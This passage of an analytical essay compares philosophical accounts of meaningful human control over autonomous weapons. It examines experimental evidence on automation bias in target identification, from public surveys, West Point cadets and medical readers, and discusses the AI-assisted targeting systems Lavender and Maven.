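Other research suggests that he underrates fast thinking. In 2017 Bago and De Neys had people answer reasoning problems instantly while remembering a pattern, and then let them reconsider. Most of those who ended with the right answer had given it the first time. In a 2009 paper, Kahneman and Gary Klein, who studies expert intuition, agreed that such intuition deserves trust where the setting is regular and the expert has learned it through good feedback. Targeting often fails this test, because the enemy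 tries to deceive and operators may never learn what a strike hit. The four properties are probably better treated as mistakes people often make under pressure than as fixed traits of one mental system. Sharkey's conditions on time, information and attention would make sense on either view.

### A standard that a catapult would fail

Horowitz and Scharre criticize ICRAC's 2014 conditions, which became Sharkey's five. They point out that people have used weapons without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If such control has hardly ever existed in war, they argue, the definition does little to clarify what autonomy changes. They prefer Article 36's demand for "adequate" information, which they take to mean enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.

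As an example of control that is clearly not meaningful, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on, without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends on sensors, but can combine their readings with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation. Horowitz and Scharre also allow people to divide the judgement between them. Soldiers entering a building can rely on a commander's decision to send them in, provided they don't trust it blindly and still answer for their own actions.

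The critics are right about "full" awareness, and Sharkey would lose little by accepting "adequate" instead. The condition about aborting an attack is easier to defend. A rock lands within seconds of the decision to throw it, so circumstances have little time to change. A weapon that circles for hours may attack in circumstances its commander never considered, and the longer the delay, the more the commander needs a way to stop it.

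They derive their own standard from what militaries already do, so it can't show that current practice is poor. They find meaningful control in every kind of engagement they describe, including those involving the supervised defensive systems of at least 30 countries. They say these systems have raised no significant questions in decades of use, yet a footnote in the same paper gives the Patriot shootdowns as a real case of an accountability gap.

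The two sides are closer on missile defence than their general statements suggest. ICRAC said in 2014 that systems such as Phalanx may be acceptable against incoming shells and missiles if the surroundings are predictable, the risk to civilians is low and a person is constantly watching. Sharkey's 2018 paper omits this exception and rejects level 4 outright.

### Tracking and tracing

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons to act otherwise. A person with a severe fear of open spaces, for example, can be excused for not going out to help someone in the street if they see good reason to go but are unable to act on it.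 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its operators and its interface as a single decision process and adapt both conditions to it.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If there were children at the target, the system would have to detect them, and the attack would have to change if the commander's reasons called for it. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave the right answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. In the case of the truck at the farm, if the label would still have read "weapons transfer" when the men were loading rakes, the software was responding only to long, thin objects, and the operator's careful thought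 might not have corrected it.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it does and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. This responsibility can come from an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because of the decision to drink. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no single person meets the condition.

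Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account explains better than Sharkey's scale why a person who approves an attack may lack control. It also leaves open whether a highly autonomous weapon could be under control, although they thought the robots of 2018 could not track what the law requires on an unstructured battlefield. Control in their sense doesn't make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime may be fully in control.

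Tracking is hard to apply, though, because someone has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity and make the framework easier for designers to use. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. The tracing condition may demand very little of the operator during an attack, because the one person who understands the system could be far from the console.

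### Different missions, different levels

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini keep Sharkey's five levels but reject a single rule for all weapons. They want control to prevent unlawful harm when a weapon malfunctions, to ensure someone is accountable, and to leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. Militaries would have to use level 1 or 2 by default. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about a weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works.

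Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 3 for a target that people had chosen in advance, because the operator would only have to confirm that nothing had changed. They would accept level 4 for purely defensive systems that stop shells and rockets. Sharkey's version of level 4 gives the person "restricted time" to veto, but Amoroso and Tamburrini leave those words out, which makes the exception easier to accept. Weapons that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm are harder to predict, so they would require control closer to levels 1 and 2 for such weapons. They reject level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target.

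They treat Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets within an area marked by its operator, as a borderline case, but they would not make it an exception, because in that mode the missile in effect selects the target, not the operator. By their account, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow the original version, which had only this mode. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

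Varying the level seems sensible, but earlier disasters cast doubt on the assumptions behind the exceptions. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) give the high seas as an example of a structured setting where level 3 might be enough for targets that nobody had planned to attack. Flight 655 was over the sea when the Vincennes shot it down. Patriot is a defensive system, but it killed three friendly airmen. A rule based on a weapon's purpose can overlook who else is in the area, though Amoroso and Tamburrini do rule out level 4 for vehicle-protection systems where there are many civilians.

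Operators may also find it hard to confirm that nothing has changed, because they have to notice something the plan doesn't mention, and people who expect no change can easily miss one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would train operators to recognise the machine's limits and their own automation bias, and would require software to show its information and explain its proposals in terms a person can understand. An explanation could still mislead the operator at the farm if it included only the evidence for rifles.

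### Certifying the weapon beforehand

Sharkey cites Cummings's experiment against level 3, but she reached a very different conclusion from his. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls meaningful human control "illusory" and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. She argues that time pressure, stress and too much information make last-moment decisions prone to error. Requiring a person to make them may therefore cause mistakes without giving that person real control.

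She would move the judgement to two earlier points. Senior commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Manufacturers and the military would then have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. In her view, the Tomahawk already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings. She judged the computer vision of 2019 too unreliable for moving targets and wanted people to keep that task for the time being. But if a machine proved better than people at it, she thought militaries would be obliged to use it.

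One of her cases is a serious problem for Sharkey's scale. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People made the identification, so having humans do it instead of a program was not enough to prevent the mistake. Sharkey could answer that the pilots lacked the awareness and time that level 1 requires, but then those conditions matter more than whether a program proposed the target.

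Cummings's other case counts against her own proposal. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse and the review process missed the error. Missions against fixed targets usually allow days or weeks of planning, and here the advance approval of the target failed. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but says the line of accountability is clear.

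Certifying the weapon is difficult too. She acknowledges that engineers could not predict when a vision algorithm would misidentify something, or test it adequately for such errors. Even a weapon that identifies targets better than people on average could carry out an unlawful attack, for example if a family moved into the building after the weapon was certified. Someone, or some part of the system, still has to notice the family and be able to stop the attack.

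In all of these accounts, pressing a button is not enough for control. The accounts differ on when a person has to exercise judgement, and therefore on how much the operator must still be able to think through just before an attack.

| Account | Where it places the human judgement | What it demands of the operator's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | With the operator or commander, before and during each attack | Deliberation about this target, with full awareness of the area |
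| Horowitz and Scharre | With several people, each responsible for their own part | A conscious decision, with enough information to judge whether it is lawful |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Anywhere in design or use, if the system responds to it | Possibly little, if someone else understands the system and accepts responsibility |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | In choosing the target, or in approval or veto where states agree | Critical use of the machine's advice and alertness to changes |
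| Cummings | In approving targets and certifying weapons beforehand | Little during the attack, once the weapon has proved better than people |

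## Experiments on identifying targets with AI advice: the public and West Point cadets

Sharkey expects a person who has to approve a program's targets to go along with the program, but the Tomahawk experiment he cites did not test this. More recent experiments come closer to testing it. Each participant decides whether something is a friend or an enemy, sees an AI's answer, and can then change their own. The AI is wrong about half the time, so the researchers can see how often it misleads people.

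### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest of these experiments, a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults. Roughly 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

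All participants began with five untimed practice rounds and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten real trials followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft's distinguishing features. In the harder trials, one feature could be missing altogether.

After most answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" on such images or was "still undergoing testing". They then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one in nine trials, they received no advice and their first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing.

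On average, people changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted about half of all first answers, so people switched to the AI's answer in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements.

This figure measures how much the advice influenced people, which isn't the same as automation bias, because it includes people whom the AI corrected as well as people whom it misled. Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, where guessing would average 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, and has a decent reason to follow it if the adviser is said to have been extensively tested.

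Less skilled people changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. The label mattered to people with perfect practice scores, who changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time for a tested AI and 16 per cent for one in testing. People with low scores treated the two much the same.

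People deferred to human advisers as well as machines. They changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think even a half-trained algorithm is better than a half-trained analyst.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's background in AI affects how much they rely on it. They expected something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount. They measured background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it or of programming,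 and two quiz questions.

The results roughly followed the predicted pattern. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with no background, rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, the estimates were 19, 29 and 22 per cent.

The high-scoring end of that curve is based on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three quarters scored below 0.313 on the index. The published coefficients give the estimate of 16 per cent for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 they give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. The raw averages also fall at higher scores, so the curve probably does bend, but it rises and then falls by only about five percentage points.

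Another result is more relevant to calibrated trust. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the least AI background changed their answers for the better only about half the time, no better than chance, while those with the most background did so nearly 70 per cent of the time. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose when to defer to it more than it changes how often they defer. However, this result depends on the same small group with the most AI background.

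### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become Army officers. A course director emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. The survey took about 12 minutes, and cadets received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the points in the course for completing it. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

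The cadets followed wrong AI advice much less often, whichever way one counts it:

| Result in the easier trials | Cadets | Public | Trials counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only trials in which the AI was wrong |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Apparently all trials with AI advice, right or wrong |

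Kahn and colleagues used only the easier trials for these figures, because participants could see enough in them to work out the right answer themselves. The adjusted estimates control for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are about twice as high as 3.9 and 9.0 mainly because the lower percentages seem to include every trial in which an AI gave advice, rather than because of the adjustment. Each participant had five easier trials, and four of the nine possible versions of a trial involved AI advice. This gives about 524 trials with AI advice for the 236 cadets and about 1,560 for the 702 members of the public, very close to the 516 and 1,592 that Kahn and colleagues report. In about half of those trials the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The higher percentages leave those trials out, so they better show how often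 people follow an AI that is wrong.

Even the higher figures probably understate how easily wrong advice swayed people, because they include cases where someone's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. If people were as accurate in the real trials as in practice, cadets' first answers were right about 77 per cent of the time and the public's about 52 per cent. On that assumption, cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it after wrong advice roughly 11 per cent of the time, and members of the public did so roughly 35 per cent of the time.

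### The figures for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. If this were true, armies would need to worry more about officers ignoring their software than about officers following it.

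But the figures can't support that conclusion. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and classed correct advice that people didn't follow as "rejected". So a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

The appendix does not say whether they removed such cases, but they almost certainly did not. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, cadets received correct advice about 258 times, and 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, count as aversion. Cadets who could identify 77 per cent of aircraft in practice can't have started with the wrong answer that often, so in most of the 229 they must have already agreed with the AI. The same is true of the public, with 718 out of about 796. The figures therefore don't measure how often people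 reject advice that contradicts them, and the amount of real algorithm aversion in the experiment is unknown.

### What protected the cadets

Cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while it made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The matched public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The summary tables put overall switching at about twice these rates, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the cadets switched less by either count.)

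A sensible officer should pay attention to testing. But in this experiment the label was false, and the cadets who relied more on the advice because of it were trusting something no more accurate than a coin toss. Officers using real systems usually can't check the tests either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if following standing procedures makes soldiers rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the result can be just as bad even when the soldiers themselves aren't biased, which is close to what happened to the Patriot crews.

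Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives the idea little support, since it found no significant link between participants' AI background and how many errors they made.

Skill is a good alternative explanation. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who know the answer have less reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores was meant to account for this, but five rounds measure skill very roughly. Someone who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right.

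The cadets were also attending an American military academy and 72 per cent of them were men, while the matched public came from nine countries and 57 per cent were women. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technology, but people's expectations of AI may have changed. The public agreed, by a margin of 27 percentage points, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the cadets disagreed by a margin of 7. West Point may have made the cadets sceptical, but so may seeing chatbots make mistakes, as many students had by 2025. Surveying other American students of the same age in the same month as the cadets would have helped to separate these explanations.

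The estimate for the cadets is also based on only 20 mistakes, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) is entirely below the public's (15.0 to 21.3 per cent), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The survey conditions were very different from those in a targeting cell. The survey took 12 minutes, nobody was at risk, and the cadets had not spent months using a machine that was nearly always right. Serving officers may do worse or better. In the similar drone task in *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers did make more bad choices when the AI recommended them.

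The design also left out omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A missing alert seems harder to notice than a wrong one. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

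### A robot that disagreed at random

Participants in the aircraft survey only had to name the aircraft. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) added a decision about whether to fire. Participants saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths too, so they could not avoid harm by never firing.

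In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Half carried a symbol for enemies, and the other half carried a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed with the participant's answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of which answer was correct. The participant answered again, heard whether the robot agreed with the new answer, and decided whether to launch a missile.

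| | Students, in the laboratory | American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These participants deferred to the advice much more often than those in the aircraft survey, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The robot's appearance mattered little. Students reacted the same way to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. Online, when the advice contradicted their identifications, participants changed 65.1 per cent of them if it came from a plain machine using a text box and 67.9 per cent if it came from a talking humanoid.

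People were less likely to change their minds when they had first thought the targets were civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice from a machine may be less likely to persuade people to kill than to dissuade them from killing. This is mildly reassuring, but on the battlefield, software may label someone a fighter before any human has formed a view.

"Overtrust" is a slightly unfair word for what the participants did, because they never learned which answers were right and could judge the robot only by how often it disagreed with them. If a participant is right more often than chance, an adviser who disagrees half the time must be guessing. But few people would notice this over 12 trials, and it helps only if they know they are doing well. The students were right 72 per cent of the time, yet their average confidence was only 55 out of 100. The online participants rated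 the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. When the robot kept disagreeing, participants seem to have concluded that the mistakes were their own.

The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people trust a robot more than they would trust a stranger. The aircraft survey suggests that a well-tested human would have been at least as persuasive. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent reversed their decisions more often, which makes it less likely that they were just being polite.

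Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. They made it hard enough to leave people unsure, and the picture with the symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke. The result applies best to an operator who has seen something briefly, can't look again and has no other source of advice than the machine.

People seem less willing to accept a machine's opinion on a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, several participants doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is compatible with Holbrook's findings, because Holbrook's robot gave advice only about which symbol had appeared. Targeting software mostly gives that kind of advice too. An operator could refuse on principle to let a machine decide who should die and still accept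 its identification of someone as a fighter, which may determine whether that person is killed.

In both the aircraft and robot experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting system that shows its proposal first doesn't let the operator do this. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The rates above may therefore be too low for such a system.

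### Do experts do better on their own tasks?

Members of the public have no reason to be good at recognising aircraft, and may have little reason to try. Experts doing their own jobs might be harder to mislead.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found some support for this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which examines why studies of AI advice contradict one another. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on unfamiliar work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three gave experts something like their real work and found much weaker signs of bias. These add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are slightly inexact. All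 four studies that found no bias used experts on suitable tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche think incentives explain much of the difference, because crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. Other explanations fit the pattern equally well. Experts know more, care more about the result and can often tell at a glance that a suggestion is absurd, and comparing studies can't separate the effects of these advantages. The evidence is also limited, since only 12 of the 41 papers Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed tested a system on its intended expert users.

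Medicine has produced results that are harder to square with the idea that experts are safe. Romeo and Conti describe two experiments in which doctors read scans or heart tracings, which is the sort of work they do every day:

| Readers | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
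| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Doctors not specialising in cardiology | 86.4% | 27.4% |
| Cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |

The radiologist figures come from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, and the heart tracing figures from Bond and colleagues. Experience helped, because when the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners. But their accuracy still fell by nearly 37 percentage points. The samples were small, with 27 radiologists and 30 doctors, and doctors in an experiment know that no patient will suffer. Even so, these readers were trained, had the image in front of them and were answering the kind of question they answer at work.

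The problem seems to persist with more recent software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 article, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

Experience also seems to protect against only one kind of error. In the mammogram study, the less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a risk category that was too high, which is a commission error, but all three groups made omission errors at similar rates. If soldiers are like radiologists in this respect, the West Point result could be sound without showing whether the same cadets would notice a family that the software had failed to flag.

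Experts' opinions of a machine are a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. Romeo and Conti report that radiologists in a study by Gaube and colleagues rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. This is a reason for caution about the sceptical comments in *Robots in the moral loop* and the cadets' doubts that AI is more accurate than people.

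Ziadeh and Knoche are probably right that studies of crowd workers exaggerate the problem. Experts working on their own tasks should do better than the public did in the aircraft survey, especially when they can check the machine's advice against what they know independently, though targeting analysts often can't do this.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to check

One response to all this is to build a more accurate machine, and accuracy does help. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 experiment, people with a highly reliable aid made more accurate decisions than people with a less reliable aid or none, and the benefit came on the difficult task. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, although people missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong.

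A good machine becomes a problem when it fails. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies in which people could in principle have checked the automation and done the task by hand. Kahn and colleagues quote its finding that people made significantly more over-reliance errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

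*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) reports an experiment in which forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants were much worse at spotting the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant. The consistency of a machine's reliability therefore seems to matter as well as its accuracy, perhaps because periods of poor performance prompt people to keep checking.

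Checking takes effort, and an operator who has checked 200 proposals from a very reliable machine and found nothing wrong has correctly learned that the effort is usually wasted. Lyell and Coiera add that bias appears even when people have only one task, typically when the machine's answer is hard to verify, and they attribute this to mental load. The prescribing experiment complicates that explanation, because neither harder tasks nor interruptions made its participants more biased. But the difficulty of checking is surely part of the problem in targeting, where confirming that a man is a fighter may take days of surveillance.

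An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 proposals. Its operators know it is unreliable, so they check carefully and catch 60 of them, and 40 get through. A better system makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000, but its operators have almost stopped checking and catch one, so nine get through. The better system causes far fewer wrong attacks, and Cummings would presumably choose it. Yet its operators stop only a tenth of its mistakes, and on Sharkey's view they would hardly be controlling it.

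Suppose the army moves the better system from open desert to a crowded city, where it too makes 100 mistakes in 1,000. Operators who still catch only one in ten will let 90 through, more than twice as many as with the system nobody trusted. They had good reason to trust the machine in the desert, and they have no reason to start checking again unless someone tells them conditions have changed.

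## AI target lists in war: Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran

Israel used target lists made with software in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did so in Iran from February 2026. Unlike the researchers who tested the West Point cadets, nobody outside these militaries knows what the screens showed or how often the advice was wrong. Much of the public evidence comes from officials who would not give their names, so it matters who made each claim.

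### From surveillance to a proposed target

Militaries collect far more imagery than their analysts can look at, so a decision-support system reviews it first. A satellite company's technology chief said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

In the American system, Maven Smart System, computer-vision models search drone and satellite feeds for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one. The software puts these detections on a map with radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. When a user selects a detected target, an algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it. The user compares them by time,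 distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program.

Listing people is harder for a program, because membership of an armed group isn't visible from the air and has to be inferred from other evidence. Suppose a program scores every man in a city from 0 to 100 by how closely his phone records resemble those of known fighters. One man scores 85 because he often changes phones and regularly calls a fighter. He may be a fighter too, or he may be the fighter's brother, who repairs phones. If the commander lists everyone who scores above 90, the man is left off, but he is added if the commander needs more targets and lowers the cut-off to 80. So before an operator opens the man's file, whoever set the cut-off has already done much to decide whether he becomes a target.

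Neither kind of program is an autonomous weapon, because a person has to approve the attack, but both help select the targets. On Sharkey's scale, such software is at level 2 if people really choose from the list and level 3 if they just confirm what is on it.

The software can also contribute to a wrongful attack when it detects an object correctly, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work. The attack killed two of them and blew off the survivor's right arm. The US military rejected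 the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI that generated targets. The investigation describes a system, also called Lavender, designed to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the most junior. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

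The officers also said that they treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision" (reprinted by Progressive Hub). One officer said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man (reprinted by Longreads, 2024). The system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, according to +972 Magazine.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It said its tools helped analysts manage information, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. In a statement quoted in an AI Incident Database article, the military said its rules require analysts to verify targets through "independent examinations". According to the same article, the military had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

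| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The military used automatic tools to produce targets quickly | Documented: the military said so itself |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Reported by unnamed officers; disputed, since the military denies using AI to identify operatives |
| About 10 per cent of its results were wrong | Reported by unnamed officers |
| Officers could adopt the list without examining the raw data | Reported by unnamed officers; disputed, since the military says its rules required independent checks |
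| Review took about 20 seconds a name | Reported by one unnamed officer about his own work; disputed |
| Commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative | Reported by unnamed officers |

The denial rules out less than it first appears to. An army could call a program an information tool if it scores people and leaves an analyst to draw the conclusion, and an army can have a rule that its officers don't follow. But the six officers may not have seen how the whole army worked, and The Conversation notes that much of the story depends on them.

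Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation for their view that the first reports were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They make this argument in a footnote and say the controversy is outside the scope of their paper, so the footnote is not a full rebuttal. The two accounts are also compatible, because officers have less reason to spend long on each name if commanders have already decided that the list is good enough.

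### An order to accept errors

Officers can approve names this quickly without automation bias. An officer may know that one name in ten is wrong, and that commanders have approved the list despite the errors. +972 Magazine reported that the army gave officers "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists. If so, an officer who passed a wrong name was doing what the army allowed, and teaching officers about automation bias would have changed very little.

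If the army had told its officers to check every name against the raw intelligence, and they had stopped because the list was usually right, the log would still show an approval after 20 seconds. Training or a better display might help in that case, but only a new order would help if the army had never required the check.

Commanders can misjudge a machine too, and an average error rate can make this easier. A rate of 10 per cent applies to the list as a whole and does not show whether a particular man on it is a fighter. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that, and it sets no error rate low enough for them to stop checking.

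Correctly identifying a target doesn't make an attack lawful either. According to The Conversation, +972 also described a system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when a marked man came home, often to his family. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), citing the same investigation, reports a limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for an attack on a junior fighter. That limit would apply even if every target were correctly identified. Under a limit of 15, attacks on 100 correctly identified junior fighters could kill 1,500 civilians. This is the most the limit would allow, not an estimate of what happened, but it shows that commanders' rules about civilian deaths can matter more than the software's accuracy.

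One officer said that using the machine "made it easier", as Cummings's idea of a moral buffer would predict. But a single remark can't show whether he would have acted differently without the machine.

### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90 per cent correct, so that 100 people are on it by mistake. One team spends 20 seconds on each name and catches 10 per cent of the mistakes. Another spends 20 minutes on each and catches 70 per cent. To keep things simple, neither team removes anyone who belongs on the list.

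| | 20 seconds a name | 20 minutes a name |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names removed | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong names left | 90 | 30 |
| Share of the remaining list that is wrong | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 333 hours |
| People needed to finish in one eight-hour shift | 1 | 42 |

The quick review hardly changes the list, which was 10 per cent wrong to begin with. The slow review takes 60 times as long, but the additional 328 hours remove 60 more wrong names, or about five and a half hours of work for each person who should not have been on the list. An army that can bomb 1,000 places can probably find the 42 analysts needed for the slow review.

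Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly 51 people working eight hours a day for 30 days. If the officers' account is right, the short reviews were as much a choice about staff and pace as a necessity. Not everyone on a list that long can be about to escape within minutes, though an army could reasonably argue that some targets will.

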